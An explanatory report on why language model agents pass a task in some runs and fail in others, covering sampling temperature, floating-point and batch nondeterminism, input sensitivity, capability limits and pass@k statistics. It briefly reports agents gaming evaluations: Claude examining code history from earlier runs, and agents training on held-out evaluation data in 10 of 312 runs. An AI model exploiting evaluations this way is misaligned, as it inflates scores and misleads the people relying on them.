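# Sampling randomness, input sensitivity and capability limits in measuring the reliability of language model agents

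## How a language model agent is run and scored

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in steps by calling software tools. Companies use agents to repair code, search the web and handle customer-service requests. Developers measure them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for telling success from failure. People tend to call an agent unpredictable when it passes a task one day and fails it the next. That word covers at least four things: the random choice of words, small numerical differences in how the hardware computes the model, sensitivity to how the request is phrased, and tasks that are beyond the agent's ability. All four can look the same in benchmark results. Looking at a single run shows why. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task,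 from the first prompt to the graded outcome.

### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to its developer, Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings*, the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." has five tokens, because "tokenizer" splits into "token" and "izer" and the full stop counts as one.

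Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. Teaching notes from the University of New Mexico describe the same cycle. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred draws, and each draw changes the text that later ones depend on.

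Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. In lecture slides from the University of Washington it enters as a divisor T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

Here s(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87 percent, and raising it to T = 2 lowers that probability to 51 percent. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

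Identical prompts often give different replies even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Anthropic warns users of its models that even at temperature zero "the results will not be fully deterministic". On several recent models, users cannot set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter from any request that uses reasoning (text that the model generates before its answer), and users cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the parameter. Anyone outside the company who repeats a run on such a model therefore cannot turn off sampling, and gets its effects mixed with those of the hardware.

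### The agent loop

An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, feeds back their results and determines when to stop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this process as a loop for agents that repair software. At step k, the model receives a context Cₖ, which holds everything that has happened so far, and generates a response Gₖ, which may include a tool call. The environment returns a result Rₖ, such as the output of a test. The scaffolds studied in the paper append Gₖ and then Rₖ to Cₖ to form the context for the next step. If two runs differ by one token in the first response, they can make different tool calls and get different results, and may have little in common from then on.

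*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loop to customer service, with an agent that serves customers of a shop or an airline. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, such as cancel_reservation, and a written policy on matters such as baggage and refunds. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In a typical run, the customer asks for a cancellation, and the agent looks up the reservation, checks it against the policy, asks for confirmation, calls the tool and reports the refund. The scaffold allows at most 30 actions.

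When the conversation ends, a grading program makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one correct final state, and it searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, such as an amount of money. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is the product of the two. A run that cancels the right booking but quotes the wrong refund gets 0, the same as a run that does nothing.

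### What one run measures

A benchmark score is the average of these zeros and ones. It is usually called pass@1, the probability of success in one run, averaged over the tasks. The corresponding figures for k runs are pass@k, for at least one success, and pass^k, for success in all k. Each task has its own success probability, which is the agent's chance of success on that task, with its exact wording, over all possible runs. This probability may be 90 percent on one task and 50 percent on another, as in an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

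Researchers can't directly observe an agent's probability of solving a task. A single run is like one toss of a coin of unknown bias. A success rules out only a probability of zero, and a failure rules out only a probability of one. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers still run the agent once per task and report the fraction solved. This is defensible for an average over several hundred tasks, since good and bad luck partly cancel, though the average is still somewhat noisy. For any particular task, one result is very little evidence of the success probability, and if the agent failed, the result doesn't show why.

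### One booking, four ways to fail

Take an invented agent in the style of τ-bench's airline tasks. A customer wants to cancel a booking and get the money back.

Suppose first that the operator sends the identical request many times at an ordinary temperature, and the agent fails one time in three. In the failed runs, a token drawn early on leads the agent to skip looking up the fare type, and it then refuses a cancellation that the policy permits. Differences between runs that come from drawing tokens at random are sampling noise.

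When the operator sets the temperature to zero and repeats the request, some runs still end in a cancellation and others in a refusal, although no tokens are drawn at random. The likely cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. This is called computational nondeterminism. Both it and sampling noise are forms of run-to-run variation, which is any difference in outcome between runs with identical input.

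A third possibility is that the agent succeeds whenever the customer writes "cancel my booking" and fails whenever the customer writes "call off my booking". The task, information and correct answer are the same in both, so the change is an admissible rewording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as another such pair. An agent has input sensitivity if its success probability differs between such wordings.

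Finally, the refund may depend on a calculation involving a partly used ticket, a fee and a voucher. The agent gets it wrong on every run and in every wording. The calculator tool that τ-bench provides does not help, because the agent enters the wrong amounts. A failure that persists across repeated runs, admissible rewordings and reasonable scaffolds is a capability limit. If the calculator had fixed the error, the fault would have been in the scaffold.

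Put four such agents, each with one of these weaknesses and no other, on a benchmark of 100 cancellation requests:

| Cause of failure | Where the 60 successes come from | The same 100 requests again | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 60 tasks succeed two times in three, 40 succeed every second time | About 60 successes, on partly different tasks | Several runs with a check on the result; sometimes a lower temperature |
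| Computational nondeterminism, at temperature zero | 20 tasks always succeed, 80 succeed every second time | About 60 successes, on partly different tasks | Serving software that computes the same request the same way every time |
| Input sensitivity | 60 customers wrote "cancel", 40 wrote "call off" | The same 60 successes | Training or instructions that cover varied phrasing |
| Capability limit | 60 refunds need no calculation, 40 do | The same 60 successes | A more capable model, or a handover to a person |

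All four agents in the table have an expected score of 60 percent. With one run per task, an evaluator sees about 60 ones and 40 zeros for each agent and can't tell them apart. Repeating the requests separates the agents into two pairs, but it doesn't distinguish input sensitivity from a capability limit, because the wording of each request stays the same.

Different causes of failure need different remedies. With a success probability of two in three, at least one of three independent runs succeeds 96 percent of the time, so retries are an easy remedy for sampling noise, provided that something can identify the successful run before the agent changes the customer's booking. Retries do not help with the refund calculation. An agent that fails on the phrase "call off" will keep failing when retried, although rephrasing the request once would have solved the problem. Lowering the temperature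 does not help an agent already running at zero. Even when sampling noise is the cause, lowering the temperature is risky because greedy decoding may choose the path that fails.

Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs of an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the shop tasks. They traced four failures to faulty instructions for the simulated customer and sorted the other 36 by type of mistake. In 55 percent of these, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or the customer the wrong information. In 25 percent it took the wrong kind of action, and in 19 percent it left part of the request undone. These categories are useful to someone repairing the agent, but the sample had only one run per task, so it cannot show whether the agent would make the same mistake again or would have avoided it if the customer had used different words.

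### Variation that does not come from the model

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability, alongside sampling and hardware. One source that is easy to miss is the simulated customer. In the τ-bench experiments, the agent ran at temperature zero and the customer at temperature one, so the customer phrased the same wish differently from run to run. Yao and colleagues intended this, to test whether the agent copes with varied conversations. But it means that the agent's input changes each time a task is repeated, so its sensitivity to input will look like run-to-run variation. The simulated phrasing may also differ from that of real customers; the full title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones.

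Tasks that involve the live web have a similar problem, since a page may change between runs or fail to load during one. Data left over from earlier runs can also affect results. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history of code changes from previous runs.

When a language model grades the answers, its verdicts can vary between runs, just as the agent's replies do. Human graders also disagree with one another. A grading program gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, but that verdict can be wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where one fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grading and tasks repaired and a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95 percent. Faulty tasks are especially misleading because agents fail them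 every time, which looks like a capability limit. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, after an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24. According to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, the revised τ-bench still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single fixed answer.

### Reliability and average accuracy

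*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. For agents, average accuracy is the share of tasks solved, while reliability is how dependably the agent does what it can do. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging over the tasks. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With the true success probabilities of the four agents above as p, the average is about 0.07 for the agent with sampling noise, 0.20 for the one with computational nondeterminism, and 1 for each of the other two.

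The perfect consistency score of the agent that cannot understand "call off" is misleading, because its customers would hardly call it dependable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score robustness to paraphrase separately from consistency. The agent with the capability limit has a better claim to be reliable, because its operator can send every refund that needs a calculation to a member of staff and leave the rest to the agent. If an agent fails at random, its operator has no such rule and must check everything or accept the losses. That may be tolerable where a person approves each action anyway. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

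## Sampling noise in repeated runs

Sampling noise is the variation in outcome caused by the random numbers that pick the tokens. To observe it alone, an operator would keep the task, wording, scaffold and temperature fixed, start every run from the same state of the environment, and use a server that computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. On a pass-or-fail task, the outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p) and the size of the noise depends only on p.

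Few researchers have such a server, so most figures for repeated runs at an ordinary temperature include some computational nondeterminism and are best read as upper limits on sampling noise.

### How one token redirects a run

The model picks each token in light of everything before it, so the probability of a complete run is a product:

P(run) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens the model generates. Each factor also depends on the prompt and on any tool results that have arrived by then. The success probability p is the sum of these products over all runs that end in success. If the model draws a different first token, every later factor changes.

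Most such changes are harmless, since a sentence can open in many ways and still mean the same thing. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for exceptions in answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They replaced each token of an answer in turn with others the model could plausibly have drawn there, let the model finish the text many times from each replacement, and compared the final answers. On one question, continuations that branched off before the 34th token most often gave the correct answer, the actor Robin Tunney. From that token on, the most common answer changed abruptly to a wrong name, Mia Sara. Some of the tokens that changed an answer were only punctuation marks.

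In an agent, such a token can also change the next tool call. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". Following the first plan, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. Following the second, it searched the whole directory and produced a correct fix. Both runs were at temperature zero, so the hardware caused the initial difference, but a random draw at that point would have had the same effect.

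### The variance of a benchmark score

A benchmark averages many such outcomes. Let Xᵢ be the result of one run on task i, and pᵢ the success probability of that task. Since Xᵢ is either 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is pᵢ − pᵢ², or pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score S of one pass through all N tasks is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by N. If the draws on one task have no influence on those for another, the variances add up:

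Var(S) = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = (1/N) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same result and calls this quantity prediction noise. The result depends on the independence assumption, which holds for random draws of tokens but would fail if, say, a server fault spoiled many tasks in the same pass.

The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest, at 0.25, for a task that the agent solves half the time. It is 0.09 at a success probability of 90 percent, about 0.01 at 99 percent, and zero at 0 or 100 percent. One task that the agent solves half the time therefore contributes about as much variance as 25 tasks that it solves 99 percent of the time.

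In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none. The other two tasks each had four successes and one failure, and they accounted for all the variation in the benchmark score. If each of these tasks has an 80 percent chance of success, the formula gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Both failures occurred in the same run, which would happen one time in five if the draws were independent.

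A weaker agent or a harder benchmark leaves more tasks that pass in some runs and fail in others. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, GLM-5.1 was run five times on 32 test points. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The evaluators had deliberately picked a mid-range model to expose this variation. Sampling noise therefore depends on both the agent and the benchmark, and a figure for one pair does not apply to another.

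Benchmark scores vary less between runs than results on individual tasks do, because each score averages over many tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, reports three runs per task for eight agents. The reward for the same agent on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, while the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The agents in first, second and last place kept their ranks in all three rounds, and only close neighbours in between swapped places.

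Averaging across tasks doesn't help someone who cares about one particular task. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, even though the software started in the same state each time. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. With only one run each, the two models could have tied or differed by 0.70.

### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

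Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on repeated agent runs. They tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, in which an agent must change the code so that automated tests pass. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Each model worked in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature zero. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

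At the recommended temperatures, the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |

Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4 and 26.4 percent, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either number. Scores at temperature zero varied about as much as the others, so random token sampling cannot explain all of the variation.

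The gap between the best and worst runs is an awkward measure because it grows with the number of runs. For ten runs with a bell-shaped spread, it averages about three standard deviations. The standard deviation is more useful for judging published claims. If it is 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

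Their figures come from one benchmark and from models well behind the current best. An agent that solves nearly every task has fewer tasks in the middle range, as the OSWorld result shows, and its score will vary less. But developers replace benchmarks once agents solve nearly all the tasks, so new scores tend to come from benchmarks where scores vary more.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the position of the first token that differed. In nano-agent, the median position was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B at their recommended temperatures. Most pairs diverged within the first few percent of the run, and the median pair within the first one percent. The researchers call this a butterfly effect, in which a small early difference grows through every later step.

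Nearly all pairs of runs diverge within a few tokens, including many that end with the same result, so it is unclear how much this early split affects whether a run succeeds. The first difference is often just a change of phrasing, and the token that determines the outcome may come much later. To find that token, researchers would have to restart runs from many intermediate points, as Bigelow and colleagues did with short answers.

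### Success in at least one run, and success in all

An average score hides whether an agent solves the same third of the tasks every time or a different third on each occasion. Two other figures bring this out. If the runs are independent, k runs of task i all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k and all succeed with probability pᵢ^k. Hence:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵢ^k

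Nobody knows the pᵢ, so researchers estimate both figures from m runs per task. If cᵢ of the m runs on task i succeeded, they ask what would happen on average if one picked k of those m runs at random:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a task succeeds in three of ten runs and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no success. The task therefore contributes 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, to pass@5. It contributes C(3, 5)/252 = 0 to pass^5, because there are fewer than five successful runs to choose from.

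For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. The last two figures fall between those of two hypothetical agents with the same pass@1. The first agent always solves 34.4 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 34.4 percent. The second has a 34.4 percent chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.656⁵, or about 88 percent, and its pass^5 is 0.344⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

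Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 shows that on 37.4 percent of tasks, some of five runs would succeed and others would fail. On another 47.1 percent, all five would fail. These tasks may still be within the agent's ability, because an agent with a 10 percent chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row more often than not.

Devstral-2 in nano-agent has a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 and a pass^5 of 49.1, so five runs would include both successes and failures on 27.1 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a pass@1 of 87.2 percent on the 50 OSWorld tasks and its pass@5 is only 88.0, so retries there would gain its operator almost nothing. Retries help a good deal with DeepSWE-preview if the operator can recognise a correct patch.

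### How much of the variance comes from the runs

The variance formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from a reported standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their published figures are enough for it. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 0.015. Squaring this and multiplying by 500 tasks gives an average of about 0.11. If someone runs a randomly chosen task once, the total variance of the outcome is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. Roughly half of this would then be run variance, and the other half would be task variance, which arises because some tasks are harder for this agent than others.

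That estimate is rough because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 25% in either direction, and squaring it widens the uncertainty. The true value of the average, estimated here at 0.11, could easily be 0.07 or 0.17. For the same reason, the differences between 1.0 and 1.5 in the table above may be due to chance.

Results for individual tasks contain much more information about run variance than overall scores do. Wang illustrates this with 100 coin-flip tasks, each run five times. One can estimate the run variance from the spread of the five overall scores or from the disagreement between runs within each task. Estimates from the overall scores have about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual tasks.

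The pass@5 and pass^5 figures contain some of this task-level information, so they provide a check. If q = p(1 − p), the probability that five runs of a task do not all have the same outcome is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5q − 5q². The average of this probability over the tasks is 0.374. Because q cannot exceed 0.25, the average of q must be between 0.08 and 0.10. This is a little below the estimate from the standard deviation and puts run variance at around two-fifths of the total, rather than half.

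Wang offers a simple model of why the share should be this size. He assumes that success probabilities follow a U-shaped distribution, with most tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. He uses a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average score, which makes run variance exactly half the total. For an average of 34.4 percent, this distribution gives a pass@5 of 59 percent and a pass^5 of 13 percent. The actual values of 52.9 and 15.5 percent are fairly close, and the differences are consistent with there being more tasks that the agent never solves than the distribution assumes. Wang also suggests allowing for more such tasks, because he noticed that every language model fails on some questions.

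Temperature changes how much of the variance comes from sampling. Wang compared pairs of models at two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At 0.8, most of the variance in the difference between their scores came from variation among repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. The total variance hardly changed. At a lower temperature, a model gives the same answer more often, whether right or wrong, so its probability of success on each question moves towards 0 or 1.

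### The same tools with different details

Pass-or-fail results do not show what varies inside a run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined this variation with 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending a message, or checking a calendar for conflicts. The agents had ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so the environment was not a source of variation. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

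Yagubyan scored the similarity of each pair of runs in two ways. He compared the order of tools by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, then scaled the result so that 1 means identical. The average was 0.87. He compared the details passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, by measuring the share of entries that two runs had in common at the same step. The average was 0.69. The agents mostly followed the same procedure but passed different details to the tools. Their final messages to the user matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons.

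Vague requests increased the variation. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", agreement on details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. Some of an agent's apparent inconsistency can therefore come from underspecified tasks, which allow several reasonable responses.

When a model called tools in a stable order across runs of a task, 90 percent of those runs were correct, compared with 61 percent otherwise. Agreement on details was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in details is harmless and that a changing order of tools is a warning sign. The grading partly explains these results. A run passed only if the agent had called all the required tools, so skipping one lowered both the similarity score and the correctness score. The details only had to match a loose pattern, so a harmless difference such as "Alice"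 and "alice" did not count as an error. A refund amount has to be exact, however, and wrong details and wrong information were the most common type of failure on τ-bench's shop tasks. Yagubyan's nineteen tasks are too few to establish how general the results are.

The first difference in tool calls tends to come early, as with tokens. In Yagubyan's data, 60 percent of first differences fell within the first two steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions by searching a set of documents, ten times each at temperature 0.7. For Llama 3.1 70B, the runs first split at the second step on half of the questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, that happened on only 4 to 6 percent of questions, so an early split in actions is not common to all agents.

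### Fifty-two identical runs

Most studies of repeated runs cover many tasks, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) concentrates on one. The agent receives a working program that trains a model to predict late flights, and must improve it within a fixed computing budget. The researchers then score the delivered program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. In their main experiment, they combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt and type of machine.

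The starting program scored 0.7148, and the six pairings averaged between 0.7361 and 0.7456. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation from run to run was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. Scoring added very little noise, about 0.0005 from the choice of flights and 0.0002 from retraining. When comparing two scaffolds on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker scaffold comes out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws.

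This variation includes more than sampling noise. The models ran on hosted services, and the researchers could not tell which model version they were getting or how busy the server was. They describe their measurements as the variation of the whole deployed system, which a customer would also face.

Repeated runs also revealed rare behaviour. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules of the task, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The figures above exclude these ten runs, which included the seven highest scores. The pairing that broke the rules most often did so in 5 of its 52 runs. An evaluator who ran that pairing three times would have had about a 74 percent chance of seeing no violation.

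In the same data, three runs were too few to tell which scaffold was better, but keeping the best rule-abiding result of the three reliably produced a better program. Doing so raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst pairings.

### Different routes to the same correct result

Each of these measurements depends on a choice of what counts as a difference between runs. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. Aggarwal and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra received full credit in all five runs, which took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions. In the longest run, which lasted 97 seconds, it entered formulas for successive rows and returned several times to a menu. In the shortest, which lasted 40 seconds, it selected the whole column, entered one formula and saved.

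One can argue that this agent is perfectly reliable on the task, because only the final state matters and the user got clean titles every time. The success probability estimated from the five runs is 1, and the outcome did not vary. A person who does the same chore on five different days will also vary the keystrokes, and we would not call that person unreliable. Penalising differences in route would also penalise an agent for finding a better method.

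Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, include the similarity of routes and costs in their measure of consistency, alongside the similarity of outcomes. An auditor who has to confirm that an agent followed the rules can check one fixed procedure far more easily than a new one each time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also repeats Rabanser and colleagues' point that different sequences of actions have different consequences if something interrupts the agent midway. An agent that cancels a customer's old flight before booking the new one reaches the same final state as an agent that books first, but if the connection drops between the two steps, cancelling first leaves the customer without a flight.

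Costs can vary too. In a smaller experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three identical runs of one pairing cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that successful runs of coding agents differ in cost, in how soon they make progress and in how much failed work they contain.

Much of the disagreement is about what the outcome includes. If an operator cares only about the spreadsheet, the five runs are the same. If the operator also requires the job to finish within a minute, the 97-second run is a failure, the success probability is below 1, and the difference between routes becomes sampling noise in the ordinary sense. The operator can write limits on time, cost or order of steps into the grading rule before the evaluation. Without such a rule, reporting variation in routes separately and reserving the term "sampling noise" for outcomes is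 clearer.

Varied routes may be a sign of unreliability even when the result is right. In Mehta's data, accuracy was 82 to 87 percent on questions where the ten runs took at most two different routes, and 41 to 65 percent where they took four or more. However, hard questions cause both varied routes and errors, and accounting for difficulty weakens the link considerably. It stays strong for Gemini 3 Pro, becomes slight for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappears for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steady routes can also lead to wrong answers. Claude made 61 percent of its errors on questions where it took nearly the same route every time.

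## Why temperature zero does not make an agent deterministic

Greedy decoding should always give the same reply to the same prompt, but only if the model computes the same token scores each time. On an ordinary server it often does not, because rounding can differ between runs (computational nondeterminism).

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

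Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose true sum is 1.0043. In BF16, adding them in that order gives 1.0078, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. Each token score comes from a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, so small differences like this can arise at many points.

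### Other users' requests change the order

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together on a GPU, a chip with many cores that work in parallel. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains how batches affect kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU.

When the batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so many kernels split each sum across several cores and add up the partial results at the end. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, so the rounding differs. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.

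Thinking Machines Lab showed that batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication. It computed the first row of the result alone, then again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The other rows have no mathematical influence on the first, yet some of its entries differed by as much as 1,669 between the two computations. Each entry was a sum of 4,096 products, each up to a million in size.

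Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that serving software selects kernels according to the number of tokens in the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The rounding also depends on how much of a prompt the server still has cached from an earlier request. This matters especially for agents, which send their growing context back to the model at every step.

Rounding differences usually have no effect because the most likely token is far ahead of the others, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent on one hardware set-up, while "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 percent on another. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced a split at the 280th token of a reply to a single score that changed from 24.625 to 24.5. These are adjacent values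 in BF16, so the smallest possible change reversed the order of two tokens.

### The older explanation

Before September 2025, the usual explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, was that the cores of a GPU work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from one run to the next, even when the batch is identical.

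Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding is the underlying cause but rejects timing as the main reason the order of addition changes. The kernels that generate text almost never add results in order of arrival, since engineers have found ways to fix the order with little loss of performance. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The forward pass, which turns a context into token scores, therefore gives identical results if the whole batch is the same. Its results seem random to a user only because the rest of the batch keeps changing.

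The two explanations call for different remedies. If timing were the cause, the same request could get different replies even on an otherwise idle server. If the batch is the cause, an evaluator can get identical replies by sending one request at a time, or by using kernels that add in the same order for every batch size. Yuan and colleagues compared different batch sizes and GPUs but did not repeat identical batches, so their measurements are compatible with both explanations.

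Identical batches do not always give identical results. Qi and colleagues ran the same prompt four times on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with greedy decoding and no other request in the batch, and got two different replies. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention kernel, which combines information from earlier tokens. They did not establish what happens inside that kernel, so timing may still play a part on some systems. An evaluator who relies on an idle server should first check that it gives the same reply when a prompt is repeated.

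### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

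With batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Only the kernels changed, so this is strong evidence that the batch had caused the variation. But the test did not measure whether the replies were correct, and the first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City.

The fixed order slows generation. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

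### What servers offer now

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode that is off by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have tested it with open models including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works above temperature zero, where the user sets a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws.

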